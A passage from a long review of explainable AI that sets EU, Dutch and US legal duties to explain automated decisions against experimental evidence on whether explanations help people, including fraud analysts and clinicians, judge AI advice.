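In July 2026 the EU postponed many of the Act's requirements. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, Articles 13 and 14 apply from 2 December 2027 to the systems in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to those in products such as medical devices. The stated reason was that technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

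Article 86 still applies from the general date of 2 August 2026, because the amended timetable, reproduced in Holistic AI's *Article 113*, sets no separate date for it. However, the rule that classifies systems as high-risk does not apply until December 2027. Between those dates, a rejected job applicant could argue that he already has the right to an explanation, because Annex III names recruitment systems. The employer could answer that the right does not cover any system yet, because none is legally high-risk. The text does not clearly settle which of them is correct.

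Even after 2027, many people may have no right to an explanation, because the Act applies to high-risk systems already on the market before the relevant date only if their design changes significantly after it. An employer that bought a recruitment system in 2026 and leaves it unchanged could argue that it never has to give an Article 86 explanation. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change.

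Enforcement will also take time. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, several member states have yet to appoint the authorities that will supervise certain AI systems. For now, the GDPR is a more reliable legal basis than the AI Act for someone who has been refused something by an algorithm.

### Dutch and American rules

The GDPR is the same throughout the EU, but national authorities and courts apply it. Górski reports that an Amsterdam appeal court required a company to disclose only the overall weights of the factors it used, not how they affected the individual case. That decision is hard to reconcile with the 2025 ruling, which concerns how a company used a particular person's data to reach a specific result. If a model gives income half the total weight on average, an applicant rejected because of his credit history learns little from that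 figure.

The Dutch data protection authority published a draft on explanation in April 2026, which can show what the regulator expects but does not bind companies. The authority fined Uber in August 2026, and the fine is under appeal. Evaluators therefore can't yet treat either the draft or the fine as a settled standard.

In the United States, the rules differ by state. California Privacy Protection Agency regulations, which businesses must follow from January 2027, cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making in areas such as lending, housing, employment and healthcare. Consumers can ask a business for information about the system's logic and how the business used its output to make a decision about them. To count as human involvement under the regulations, a person must know how to interpret the output, analyse it along with other relevant information,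 and have the authority to change the decision. An evaluator could test whether a radiologist meets each of these conditions.

Colorado's rules are also due in January 2027. The state's original act, passed in 2024, required a deployer to tell a consumer the principal reasons for an adverse decision and how the AI contributed to it. The consumer could correct wrong data and appeal, with human review where technically feasible. Colorado has changed the law since, so a company should design its tests around the current text. Only the state's attorney general could enforce the 2024 act, so a consumer who received a useless explanation could complain but not sue under it. A lack of lawsuits would therefore be weak evidence that the explanations worked.

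### From legal duty to measurable outcome

The table restates each duty as something an evaluator can observe. The evaluator should always compare people who receive the explanation with people who receive only the decision or the AI's output. The Colorado row follows the 2024 act.

| Duty | Applies from | Person protected | Purpose | Observable outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 15(1)(h): explain an automated decision | May 2018 | Affected person | Contestation | More people with a planted error object and identify it, with little rise in objections among the rest |
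| GDPR Article 15(1): give access to personal data | May 2018 | Affected person | Correction | People find planted errors in their records and get them corrected |
| GDPR Article 22(3): allow human review | May 2018 | Affected person | Contestation | Reviewers reverse wrong decisions and uphold right ones |
| GDPR, as interpreted in 2025: disclose claimed secrets to an authority or court | May 2018 | Affected person | Proof of fault | An independent expert can tell true explanations of the model from false ones |
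| AI Act Article 13: make the output interpretable | December 2027 or August 2028 | Operator and deployer | Oversight | Staff can say what a score means and where the system is unreliable |
| AI Act Article 14: enable human oversight | December 2027 or August 2028 | People whom the system's errors could harm | Oversight | Operators override more wrong outputs without rejecting more right ones |
| AI Act Article 86: explain the AI's role and the main elements of the decision | August 2026, but possibly without effect until December 2027 | Affected person | Contestation | People can say what part the AI played and raise a relevant objection |
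| California: explain the logic and use of the output | January 2027 | Consumer | Contestation | People can say how the business used their data and the output |
| Colorado: give reasons and allow correction and appeal | January 2027 | Consumer | Correction and contestation | Correcting a planted error leads to a new and correct decision |

These outcomes set a stricter standard than the law does. No court has said what percentage of people must find an error, and a company can comply even if some customers never read its letter. But if people who get an explanation are no better at finding errors than people who are only told they were refused, it is hard to see how the explanation enables them to challenge the decision.

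The table also shows that one explanation may have to pass several tests. Evidence that it helps operators judge more accurately when to override the system would count under Article 14 but not under Article 86, which protects the people affected by a decision.

### Explanation or justification

Some researchers think technical explanations can meet the legal duties. In 2017, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell argued that counterfactuals can help a person understand a decision, find grounds to contest it and see what would have to change for a better result, without explaining the model's internal workings. The Court's suggestion that a counterfactual might be enough for CK supports their argument.

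Górski argues that consumers should receive a justification of a decision rather than a description of how the model made it. The parties to a case expect a judge to give reasons based on the facts and the law, not to describe which neurons fired as she reached a verdict. A bank should likewise set out the facts of the case, the relevant legal and contractual rules, and an argument that connects them to the refusal. An applicant learns none of this from being told that his age contributed 40 percent to the rejection. Górski thinks that even the source code, the weights and the training data would not give him knowledge he could act on. He calls the result a "regulatory fiction", in which companies comply formally and nobody benefits.

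He also cites studies, some of them his own, in which people were unsure what to make of technical explanations. Lawyers used to arguments and evidence were shown text with the words most important to the model highlighted, and found this alien. Such reactions show that the format was unfamiliar, but not that a refused applicant would fail to understand a sentence such as "with €200 more income you would have been accepted".

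Supporters of technical explanations can reply that a justification can be unrelated to what produced the decision. In Hinns and colleagues' example, a woman would have got a loan if she had been a man. The bank could write her a well-argued letter about her income and work history that hid the discrimination even if every fact in it were true. Górski partly accepts this point, noting that an explanation can show that a model discriminates by age and so provide an argument for legal proceedings.

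Górski's comparison with judges suggests that the applicant is protected because someone can check the bank's reasons, whatever went on inside the model. A judge may have motives that she does not mention, but her stated reasons still matter because an appeal court can test them against the evidence and the law, and may overturn the judgment if they fail. He adds that a judge who relies on an expert cannot simply write that the expert decided, and that a bank should not be able to justify its decision simply by citing a credit agency's score.

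The comparison works less well for a model that decides thousands of cases, because a reason that looks sound in one case may not be the rule the model follows. Suppose a bank says it refused an applicant because his repayments would exceed 40 percent of his income. That sounds sensible, but if the bank accepted 300 of 1,000 other applicants above that limit, the limit alone cannot explain his refusal. The applicant cannot discover this from his letter, and neither can a reviewer who sees only his file. Someone has to compare the stated reason with the model's other decisions, which is a test of faithfulness.

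The 2025 ruling fits neither position completely. It rejects the bare formula, which is the most literal technical explanation, but a persuasive letter that misstates the principles "actually applied" would also fail. The European guidelines on automated decisions that Górski quotes combine the two positions. Under these guidelines, a company should describe its system by telling people which categories of data it uses and how it uses them, and justify it by explaining why it considers those categories pertinent.

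The company could follow the same pattern in a letter to CK, stating which data lowered her score, what change would have led to a contract, and why it considers those data a fair guide to whether she will pay. An evaluator can check the first two statements by running the model. For the third, independent lawyers or reviewers would need to judge whether the reason is lawful and relevant.

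## Controlled experiments: what explanations add to AI advice

Experiments on explanations compare people who get AI advice and an explanation to people who get either no support or the advice alone. Only the comparison to advice alone separates the effect of the explanation from that of the advice.

### The average effect

Haag made both comparisons in a meta-analysis, which pools the results of many experiments and gives more weight to the more precise ones. Its 27 articles contained 33 experiments in which different groups of people received different kinds of support and made decisions that were either right or wrong.

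| AI advice with an explanation, compared with | Standardised effect on accuracy | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| No support (4,589 participants) | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
| AI-only (7,706 participants) | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |
| AI-only, without studies at high risk of bias | 0.07 | −0.01 to 0.15 |
| AI-only, feature attributions | 0.11 | 0.02 to 0.19 |
| AI-only, similar examples | 0.07 | −0.14 to 0.27 |
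| AI-only, counterfactuals | −0.02 | −0.26 to 0.21 |

If individual accuracy scores have a standard deviation of 8 percentage points, as in the earlier radiology example, an effect of 0.52 means about 4 more correct decisions in every 100. An effect of 0.09 means about 7 more in every 1,000, with a confidence interval from 1 to 13. An experiment would need nearly 2,000 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a gain that small, so a single experiment that finds no benefit can rarely rule out a benefit of average size.

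The true effect may be smaller still. Haag rated each study's risk of bias, the risk that its methods distorted the result, for example because the researchers did not say how they assigned people to groups. Compared with AI advice alone, adding explanations had an effect of 0.05 in low-risk studies, 0.11 in those with some concerns and 0.28 in high-risk studies. The effect in the low-risk studies was not significantly different from zero. The ratings were also lenient, since a study could be rated low-risk without publishing its analysis plan in advance. *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues, 2022), an earlier analysis of nine articles, found no effect of explanations beyond that of AI predictions.

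Feature attribution is the only type of explanation in the table whose confidence interval excludes zero. However, the differences between the types were well within what chance would produce, so this does not show that feature attribution works better than the others. The intervals for examples and counterfactuals are wide enough to include effects larger than the one estimated for feature attribution.

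Haag's measure, the share of correct decisions, leaves out how long people took, how hard they had to think and whether they learned anything for later cases. It also does not show changes in reliance that cancel out, as when the pump operator accepted more good advice and more bad advice. And it weights all mistakes equally, so a missed cancer counts the same as a needless biopsy.

### Whether people and AI do better together

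People who receive AI advice can still do worse than the AI alone, as the pump operator did. In a 2024 meta-analysis, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone compared people working with AI against either the people or the AI alone, whichever did better. They used 370 comparisons (effect sizes) from 74 studies.

*Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) reports that people and AI working together did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. The combination did better where people were more accurate than the AI to begin with, and worse where the AI was more accurate. Explanations did not produce a gain over the better of the two.

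Berger and colleagues argue that most of these experiments gave people no chance to learn when to rely on the AI. Participants typically made about 30 decisions in one session, with no practice and no feedback on which decisions were right. Only 10 of the 74 studies included conditions with feedback. When people had explanations but no feedback, they and the AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.31 standard deviations (95 percent credible interval 0.11 to 0.48). With both explanations and feedback, they did better by 0.30 standard deviations, but the interval (−0.18 to 0.48) includes zero.

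Feedback could plausibly have this effect, because someone who learns that the AI was wrong can look back at the explanation and work out what should have warned her. But the estimate for explanations with feedback rests on only 24 effect sizes, and none of the studies gave feedback to some participants and withheld it from others, so the studies with feedback may have used tasks that suited people better. In real work, feedback is also often late or missing, for example when a radiologist decides against a biopsy.

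### Following the AI whether it is right or wrong

In the hotel-review experiment, explanations raised accuracy largely by making people defer to an AI that was much better than they were. In 2021, Bansal and others instead used an AI about as accurate as the participants.

Participants worked on the book and beer review tasks that Guo and colleagues later reanalysed, and also answered logic questions from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test. The comparison group saw the AI's answer and its confidence. People and AI together did better than either alone, but explanations did not increase this gain. They made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong.

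People may already have learned from the AI's confidence much of what an explanation could have taught them about when to be careful. Haag's AI-only condition likewise includes both experiments that showed confidence and experiments that showed only an answer. A developer who finds that an explanation beats a bare answer should therefore also test it against an answer with a confidence score, which is easier to provide and quicker to read.

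### Explanations that make an answer easy to check

In 2023, Fok and Weld argued that explanations rarely improve on AI advice alone because they rarely let people verify the answer. Most describe how the model reached its output. For example, knowing that a loan model gave great weight to income does not show whether the applicant will repay. By contrast, anyone can check a route drawn through a maze by following the line to see whether it crosses a wall.

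In the same year, Vasconcelos and others tested a similar idea using mazes, in five experiments with 731 people. They proposed that people weigh the effort of checking an AI against the benefit of being right. When mazes were hard to solve unaided, an easily checked explanation reduced over-reliance on the AI. Explanations that were harder to use reduced it less, and higher pay for correct answers also reduced it. On this view, people who ignore a complicated heat map are saving effort, and a simpler one might change their behaviour more than a warning to be careful.

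*Are model explanations useful in practice?* (Chen and Talwalkar, 2023) describes an experiment in which standard explanations failed to make checking easier. The task was a simplified version of finding suitable reviewers for scientific papers. Participants read a summary and used a model's scores to help them pick the matching article from several candidates. Highlights from standard explanation methods made participants more confident but their choices significantly worse. In one example, only a phrase about rising river levels distinguished the right article from the others, and the standard methods did not visibly highlight it.

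The researchers also tried highlighting the passages in each candidate that resembled the summary. People made better choices with these highlights than with the scores alone. The new highlights described the documents and did not explain the model, but they showed people the evidence they needed to compare.

An explanation that is easy to check in one task may be hard to check in another. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, gave students either LSAT questions or visual puzzles that required them to infer the missing panel of a pattern. The researchers chose the items so that the AI was right on six out of ten. Twenty students received each form of support. In the table, error recovery is the share of items the AI got wrong that students answered correctly.

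| Support | Puzzles: accuracy | Puzzles: error recovery | LSAT: accuracy | LSAT: error recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI answer and a language model's written explanation | 53.5–60.5% | 16.2% | 72.5% | 47.5% |
| AI answer and its probability for each option | 60.5% | 37.5% | 47.0% | 35.0% |
| AI answer only | 53.5–60.5% | – | 48.5% | 27.5% |

The range for the puzzles covers all the groups with AI support, which did not differ significantly in accuracy. Students without AI got 24.6 percent right, so nearly all the benefit came from the answer itself. On the LSAT questions, written explanations raised accuracy by 24 points. They helped students accept right answers and reject wrong ones, as the verifiability argument predicts, because a reader can check a written argument against the question. Explanations written by human experts helped less, and students who saw them got 55.5 percent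 right.

Besides how easy the explanations were to check, the tasks differed in which model wrote them: Claude 3.7 Sonnet for the puzzles and ChatGPT-5 for the LSAT. The probabilities were also less informative for the LSAT because the model was often very confident when it was wrong. With 20 students per group, the experiments could reliably detect only very large differences. The paper reports identical test results for accuracy and error recovery on the LSAT, which suggests that one set was copied by mistake. Even with the best explanations, students left more than half of the AI's mistakes uncorrected.

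### Making people decide first

An explanation cannot help someone who does not think about it. Cognitive forcing means designing a system so that people must think before accepting its advice. In 2021, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested three such designs with 199 people, who chose healthier substitutes for ingredients in photographed meals. One design asked people to decide before they saw the AI's suggestion, another made them wait for it, and the third showed it only on request.

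These designs reduced over-reliance compared with showing the suggestion and an explanation straight away. People gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most. Those who enjoy demanding mental work benefited more than others. The main comparison pooled the three designs, so it does not isolate the effect of deciding first.

People who decide first may still make poor use of what they see next. In another of Cohen and colleagues' experiments, 27 students answered each visual puzzle alone, then saw the AI's answer, then saw an explanation, and could change their answer at each step. Their accuracy rose from 37.0 to 49.8 percent when they saw the AI's answer and was 48.8 percent after the explanation. Their confidence rose only after they saw the explanation.

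Students were less likely to change their answers when they had been more confident in them. When the AI's answer differed from theirs, they switched in 82 percent of cases where they had rated their confidence 1 out of 5, and in 36 percent of cases where they had rated it 5. Reluctance to abandon a first answer protects people from bad advice when their confidence is justified, but otherwise it also keeps them from correcting their mistakes.

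### Knowing when to delegate

Explanations may be able to correct people's confidence in themselves. *Knowing (Not) to Know* describes an experiment in which 149 German estate agents estimated the listing prices of four flats. For each flat, they chose between submitting their own estimate and delegating the task to an AI whose estimate they could not see. Beforehand, some agents saw charts of how each feature of a flat, such as its living space, generally affected the AI's estimates. They also saw explanations of the AI's estimates for three example flats, but not for the four they had to price. None of the agents received feedback until the end.

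An estimate counted as correct if it was within 10 percent of the listing price. Agents who had not seen the charts expected to be correct 54 percent of the time but were correct 11 percent of the time, compared with 44 and 14 percent for agents who had seen them. The charts made agents less overconfident, but did not significantly improve the agents' estimates or change how accurate they thought the AI was. Agents who had seen the charts delegated 54 percent of flats instead of 41 percent, and the average error of the submitted estimates fell from about €335,000 to €184,000.

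Delegating more flats at random would have produced part of this improvement, because the AI was more accurate than the agents. At the error rates of the group without charts, raising delegation from 41 to 54 percent would have cut the average error to about €290,000. The remaining reduction suggests that agents also got better at choosing which flats to keep. Consistent with this, when agents had to choose before seeing any details, the charts made no difference to errors on the flats they kept. However, average errors this large may depend heavily on a few very expensive flats. If accuracy were all that mattered, the agents should have delegated every flat, since the AI alone had an average error of about €114,000.

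In a similar experiment, 200 people who worked in finance and insurance predicted whether borrowers had repaid their loans. Charts raised delegation from 53.5 to 59.1 percent and accuracy from 63.2 to 66.0 percent. People became less confident about all the loans, especially the difficult ones. Confidence fell from 67.5 to 61.0 percent for loans that people without AI had judged correctly only 46 percent of the time, and from 69.8 to 66.2 percent for loans they had judged correctly 80 percent of the time.

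The effect occurred mainly when the AI's logic differed from the participant's own. The same mechanism could do harm if the AI had learned a false pattern, because the charts might lead an expert to doubt a correct judgment. The results also concern people who had to hand over a decision without seeing the AI's answer. A plant manager deciding which inspections to automate is in that position, but a radiologist who sees the network's output is not.

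### Professional fraud analysts

Many of the participants in these experiments were students or online workers with little at stake. Two experiments at Feedzai, a company that sells fraud-detection software, used professional analysts, real online purchases and a model already in use. In the earlier one, Jesus, Bento and colleagues (*How can I choose an explainer?*, 2021) asked three analysts to approve or decline purchases the model was uncertain about. The analysts first saw only the details of each purchase, then also the model's risk score, and finally an explanation listing the six features that had affected the score most.

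| Information shown | Accuracy | Share of frauds caught | Share of genuine purchases declined | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase details | 62.0% | 35.9% | 15.7% | 59.5 s |
| Details and score | 51.0% | 25.0% | 19.6% | 44.6 s |
| Details, score and LIME | 58.6% | 27.0% | 10.1% | 50.3 s |
| Details, score and TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 25.6% | 12.7% | 43.0 s |
| Details, score and SHAP | 59.7% | 31.1% | 12.0% | 45.7 s |

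The score made the analysts faster but less accurate. Explanations appeared to recover most of the lost accuracy, but the recovery was not statistically significant. Accuracy was nearly 9 points higher with SHAP than with the score alone, with a confidence interval from about 0 to 18 points if each decision is treated as independent. The analysts also went through the three stages in the same order, so practice or fatigue could explain some of the differences.

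About half of the purchases in the experiment were fraudulent, far more than a shop would normally see, and this affects which display looks best. If 10 percent were fraudulent, and the analysts caught the same share of frauds and declined the same share of genuine purchases, they would be right 79 percent of the time with the details alone and 82 percent with SHAP, which reverses the order in the table. Approving every purchase would be right 90 percent of the time, so accuracy would be a poor measure of the analysts' work. A shop cares more about money, and approving one fraudulent order for $2,000 can cost it more than declining many genuine orders for $20.

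Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2024) changed these features in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, using a realistic fraud rate, measuring results in dollars and letting analysts escalate purchases they were unsure about. They also included placebo explanations, which looked real but were uninformative. This time, analysts did no better with explanations than with the score alone, but they took longer to decide and felt more confident.

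In the more realistic experiment, therefore, the apparent benefit disappeared and a drawback emerged. Amarasinghe and colleagues conclude that seemingly trivial design choices can make an experiment's results misleading. However, they describe the earlier gain over the score alone as significant, although Jesus and colleagues' own tests had not found it so. This makes the contrast between the experiments look sharper than it was. Several features changed at once, so it is unclear which mattered most. The new experiment, like the earlier one, had only three analysts, so its results may not hold for others, however many purchases each analyst reviewed.

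Trials like these take skilled staff away from their work, so Chen and Talwalkar suggest screening explanations by computer first. The researcher trains a program to predict the right decision from everything an analyst would see, and checks whether its predictions are more accurate when it is also given the explanation. At Feedzai, the results of this method agreed with the disappointing results from the analysts. But like Guo and colleagues' calculations, it measures how much useful information an explanation contains, not what people do with it.

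## Experiments and interviews with clinicians

An experienced doctor knows things about a case that an online worker does not, so an explanation may be more likely to help her notice when the AI is wrong. Researchers have tested this with radiologists, hospital doctors, optometrists and diabetes specialists, and have interviewed clinicians about the explanations they want. Clinicians often ask for explanations, but in most of these experiments explanations improved their accuracy little, if at all.

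### A trial with a biased model

A 2023 randomised trial by Jabbour and others in *JAMA* is a good template for testing whether explanations help clinicians catch errors. The 457 participants were hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. They read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, with symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and a chest radiograph. For each patient, they judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was a cause.

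Participants first judged two patients without AI and were right 73.0 percent of the time. They then saw AI predictions for six more patients, and about half of the participants, chosen at random, also saw image-based explanations. The predictions came from a standard model for three of the six patients and from a systematically biased model for the other three. The table shows the change in accuracy from the 73.0 percent baseline, in percentage points.

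| | Standard model (95% confidence interval) | Biased model (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) |
| Predictions and explanations | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

The harm from the biased model was far larger than the benefit from the standard model. Explanations recovered 2.3 points of the loss, or about a fifth, with a confidence interval from −2.7 to 7.2. The true effect could therefore range from slight further harm to a recovery of nearly two thirds of the loss, so a hospital could not rely on this result to show that explanations protect patients from a biased model.

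With the standard model, 2.9 of the 4.4 points gained came from the predictions, and the explanations added 1.5.

We can roughly estimate from the same figures how much bias a hospital could tolerate. Without explanations, the standard model's gain and the biased model's loss cancel out when the bias affects about 20 percent of patients (2.9 ÷ (2.9 + 11.3)). With explanations, they cancel out at about 33 percent. That improvement would be worthwhile if it were real, but the trial was too small to establish the differences it is based on.

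Clinicians may be even less able to catch an AI's errors when it has expertise that they lack. In *The explainable AI dilemma under knowledge imbalance in specialist AI*, Gomez, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked 87 optometrists which patients to refer to a specialist for glaucoma, a disease that damages the optic nerve. The optometrists were right 51 percent of the time alone and 60 percent with AI, while the AI alone was right 80 percent of the time. Explanations brought the optometrists' referrals closer to the AI's but did not make them more accurate. Moving closer to a much more accurate AI should normally help, but explanations computed after the model made its prediction also increased over-reliance on wrong recommendations, which may have cancelled out the benefit.

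### Written reasoning from GPT-4

*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) reports a more favourable result. In the study, 101 US radiologists with an average of 13.6 years of medical experience each diagnosed 20 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*'s Image Challenge, for a total of 2,020 assessments. Each case had a short description and at least one CT or MRI image, and the radiologists typed in a diagnosis instead of choosing from a list.

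The researchers randomly assigned the radiologists to four groups of 23 to 30 people. One group worked without AI. The other three saw text about each case generated by the language model GPT-4. One of these groups saw a single diagnosis with little or no explanation. Another saw a differential diagnosis, here the five most likely diagnoses with a short justification for each. The last group saw a single diagnosis with a chain-of-thought explanation.

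| | Single diagnosis | Differential diagnosis | Chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's own accuracy | 75% | 65% (80% if any of the five counts) | 80% |
| Radiologists' gain over no AI, in points | 5.0 | 2.5 | 12.2 |
| Followed GPT-4 when its diagnosis was right | 81–90% | 75–88% | 91–94% |
| Followed GPT-4 when its diagnosis was wrong | 25–31% | 63–80% | 30% |

The ranges cover cases where GPT-4's explanation was right and cases where it was wrong. For the differential diagnosis, following GPT-4 means giving the first diagnosis on the list.

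Compared with radiologists who saw a single diagnosis, the chain-of-thought group gained 7.2 points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.3 to 14.2.

Even this comparison does not fully isolate the effect of the explanation. The researchers used a different prompt for each format, and asking GPT-4 to reason step by step also changed its diagnoses. It got 16 of the 20 cases right with the chain-of-thought prompt and 15 with the plain one. One more correct case in 20 could raise a radiologist's accuracy by up to 5 percentage points. The average gain was probably smaller, since some radiologists would have got the case right anyway, but it could still be a substantial part of the 7.2 points.

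Spitzer and colleagues first tried to remove this confound by adjusting statistically for whether GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were correct. The chain-of-thought group's odds of a correct diagnosis were still about 1.7 times those of the single-diagnosis group. The researchers then looked only at cases where GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were equally right or equally wrong in every format. On these, radiologists were right 94 percent of the time with a chain of thought, 96 percent with a differential diagnosis and 90 percent with a single diagnosis, and the chain of thought had no significant advantage.

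The second comparison is cleaner, but it has little power to detect a difference. The reported percentages suggest that only eight of the 20 cases qualified. These cases were also fairly easy, since radiologists without AI got 78 percent of them right. The researchers point out that the restriction removes the cases where AI support mattered most. The experiment therefore does not show how much of the benefit came from reading the reasoning and how much from receiving better diagnoses.

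The researchers believe that the reasoning helped radiologists recognise GPT-4's errors. Radiologists who saw a chain of thought did over-rely on GPT-4 far less than those who saw a differential diagnosis, but they followed wrong answers just as often as those who saw only a single diagnosis. They did better than the single-diagnosis group because they followed right answers more often, even when the reasoning was faulty. They accepted 94 percent of correct diagnoses with an incorrect chain of thought and 91 percent of those with a correct one. If they had been checking the argument, the faulty reasoning should have made them more hesitant. However, these percentages come from different cases in each group, and GPT-4 was wrong in only four or five cases with the single-diagnosis and chain-of-thought formats.

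GPT-4 dates from 2023, and newer models are likely to make fewer and different mistakes. With a more accurate model, radiologists would have fewer errors to catch, and the researchers suggest that a differential diagnosis might then be more suitable. Even in this experiment, GPT-4 alone was more accurate than any group of radiologists, so following its advice more often would have helped them on average.

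### How a count of positive studies can mislead

Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of AI for medical images. Of the 34 that explicitly measured decisions, the reviewers counted 23 as positive, 6 as mixed, 4 as showing no effect and 1 as negative. The reviewers accepted comparisons with no AI as well as with AI alone, so some of the positive results may be due to the AI rather than its explanations.

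In one study the reviewers cite, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain MRI scans without AI, then with an AI prediction, and then with the prediction and a heat map. Their accuracy was 82.5 percent alone, 87.7 percent with the prediction and 88.5 percent with the heat map as well. The reviewers count the whole 6.0-point rise as a positive effect of explanations, but 5.2 points came before the neurosurgeons saw any heat map, and the remaining 0.8 was not statistically significant. Of the decisions the neurosurgeons changed after seeing the heat maps, 31 percent changed for the worse.

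Ud Din and colleagues recognise this elsewhere in the review, concluding that the heat maps gave the neurosurgeons no significant further improvement. They also rated most of the 51 studies at high risk of bias, largely because so few clinicians took part (a median of 10). They describe diagnostic results for three low-risk studies, and explanations did not improve diagnoses in any of them. One was the neurosurgeon study. In another, 28 clinicians diagnosed breast cancer less accurately with more detailed AI displays than with the simplest AI-only version. The third took place in a working emergency department.

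A tally also gives a significant result from six readers the same weight as one from sixty, and a gain of one point the same weight as a gain of ten. A meta-analysis such as Haag's avoids this, but Ud Din and colleagues judged the studies in their review too varied to pool.

The reviewers see more promise in explanations that show similar or contrasting cases. In one study of 16 clinicians, such examples raised accuracy from 78.8 to 80.9 percent. The largest study in this group compared counterfactual explanations, which were altered images, with two kinds of heat map. Its 118 participants, who were not experts, preferred the altered images and trusted them more. Examples may well make clinicians compare alternatives more actively, as the reviewers suggest, but there is still little evidence for this.

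Only six studies explicitly tested whether explanations protected clinicians from the AI's errors, and two of them found that they did. In one of the others, 10 clinicians followed the AI in 86 percent of cases, even though the researchers had included some that it misclassified. By contrast, 24 of 33 studies reported that explanations increased trust.

### Insulin doses with sound and shuffled explanations

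Most of these experiments concern diagnosis. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (He, Ying and colleagues, 2026) studied a treatment decision, the insulin dose for hospital patients with type 2 diabetes. Eight clinicians chose doses for 40 patients from old records. They did this once without AI, once with the AI's recommended dose, and once with both that dose and a list of the factors behind it. The rounds were at least a week apart. Three specialists agreed on a reference dose for each case.

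| | No AI | AI dose | AI dose and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average difference from the specialists' dose, in units | 1.14 | 1.01 | 0.89 |
| Confidence, from 1 to 10 | 7.18 | 7.79 | 8.49 |

The improvement from 1.14 to 0.89 units was statistically significant, but the part the explanation added, from 1.01 to 0.89, was not. Less experienced clinicians accounted for most of the gain in accuracy. Both junior and senior clinicians became more confident, although the senior clinicians did not become noticeably more accurate. Everyone went through the rounds in the same order, so practice could also have contributed.

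The researchers then gave the clinicians nonsensical explanations for 10 cases without telling them. They shuffled the factors and their scores, so the AI's dose could appear to depend on the wrong things. These explanations helped less, and in some cases did harm, particularly for junior doctors. In the hotel-review experiment, random highlights had helped. A likely reason for the difference is that doctors know what should affect an insulin dose, so a nonsensical reason can make them doubt a good recommendation or lead them to a bad one.

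However, the measure of benefit combined accuracy with confidence. A doctor who became less confident after reading a nonsensical explanation but still chose the right dose would have scored worse, even though her doubt was reasonable. The study used only 10 cases, so its result is best treated as a warning that bad explanations can do harm.

The sound explanations had a different weakness, which was that the researchers had added constraints to make them agree with medical knowledge after doctors reviewed early versions. In one case, a patient's lunchtime insulin had been cut from 6 units to 3, and his blood glucose after lunch had then risen from 11.7 to 14.8 mmol/L. The original explanation gave this combination as a reason for a lower dose, which makes no medical sense. After the researchers added a constraint, the explanation gave it as a reason for a higher dose.

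The network that recommended the dose had not changed. If it did lower the dose in response to this combination, the new explanation would hide a dangerous fault. Experts judged 74.3 percent of the items in the final explanations fully correct, compared with 52.5 percent originally. Because they judged the items against medical knowledge, their ratings measure plausibility, and a hospital would still have to test whether the explanations describe the network faithfully.

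### Time and effort

An explanation that leaves accuracy unchanged could still be useful if it saved time, and would be a burden if it took extra time. *Efficiency Pitfalls of Explainable AI in Clinical Diagnostic and Treatment Human-AI Workflows* (2026) examines efficiency, fit with workflow and diagnostic accuracy among ophthalmologists. As its title suggests, explanations can make clinical work less efficient, since doctors also have to read them. In *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?*, two clinicians who thought aloud while using explanations spent an average of 17 seconds on each list of feature attributions and more than 30 seconds on decision-tree explanations. Thinking aloud slows people down, so these times would probably be shorter in ordinary use.

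Other eye specialists worked faster with explanations. *An inherently interpretable AI model improves screening speed and accuracy* reports an experiment in which six ophthalmologists screened photographs of the retina for damage from diabetes. The AI's predictions made them more accurate, and adding explanations improved accuracy little further. But they decided significantly faster with explanations than with predictions alone or without AI. In *The Clinical Value of Explainable Deep Learning for Diagnosing Fungal Keratitis*, an earlier study of an eye infection, AI predictions slowed inexperienced ophthalmologists, and explanatory maps reduced the delay.

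A heat map may save a doctor time when she would otherwise search the whole image for what the AI had found, but a decision tree or a page of reasoning gives her more to read. A faster decision may also mean that she checked less, as with the plant operator.

The format of an explanation can also change how much mental effort it takes to use. In *Optimal presentation of decision explanations* (Chu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), 22 general practitioners diagnosed lung diseases with a conversational AI that presented its explanations as a decision tree, a flowchart, a table or highlighted text. The doctors took longest with flowcharts and reported the least mental effort with decision trees. They trusted and liked highlighted text most.

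Accuracy did not differ significantly between the explanation formats, but the task was so easy that an explanation had almost no room to help. The doctors chose from three possible answers and were right 97.5 percent of the time when the AI was reliable and 95.5 percent when it was less reliable. The experiment also had no condition in which doctors saw the AI's advice without an explanation, so it can guide the choice between formats but cannot show that a hospital needs any of them.

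### What clinicians ask for

Clinicians say they want explanations in surveys as well as in interviews. In *Bridging the AI chasm in oncology*, clinicians tried AI models for cancer imaging and then rated them. They agreed in only 23 percent of 65 responses that the user needed no further explanation to trust the AI, and in 41 percent that the user could clearly explain its findings to patients. The other 77 percent of responses on trust may include neutral ones, so they do not necessarily all indicate a wish for more explanation.

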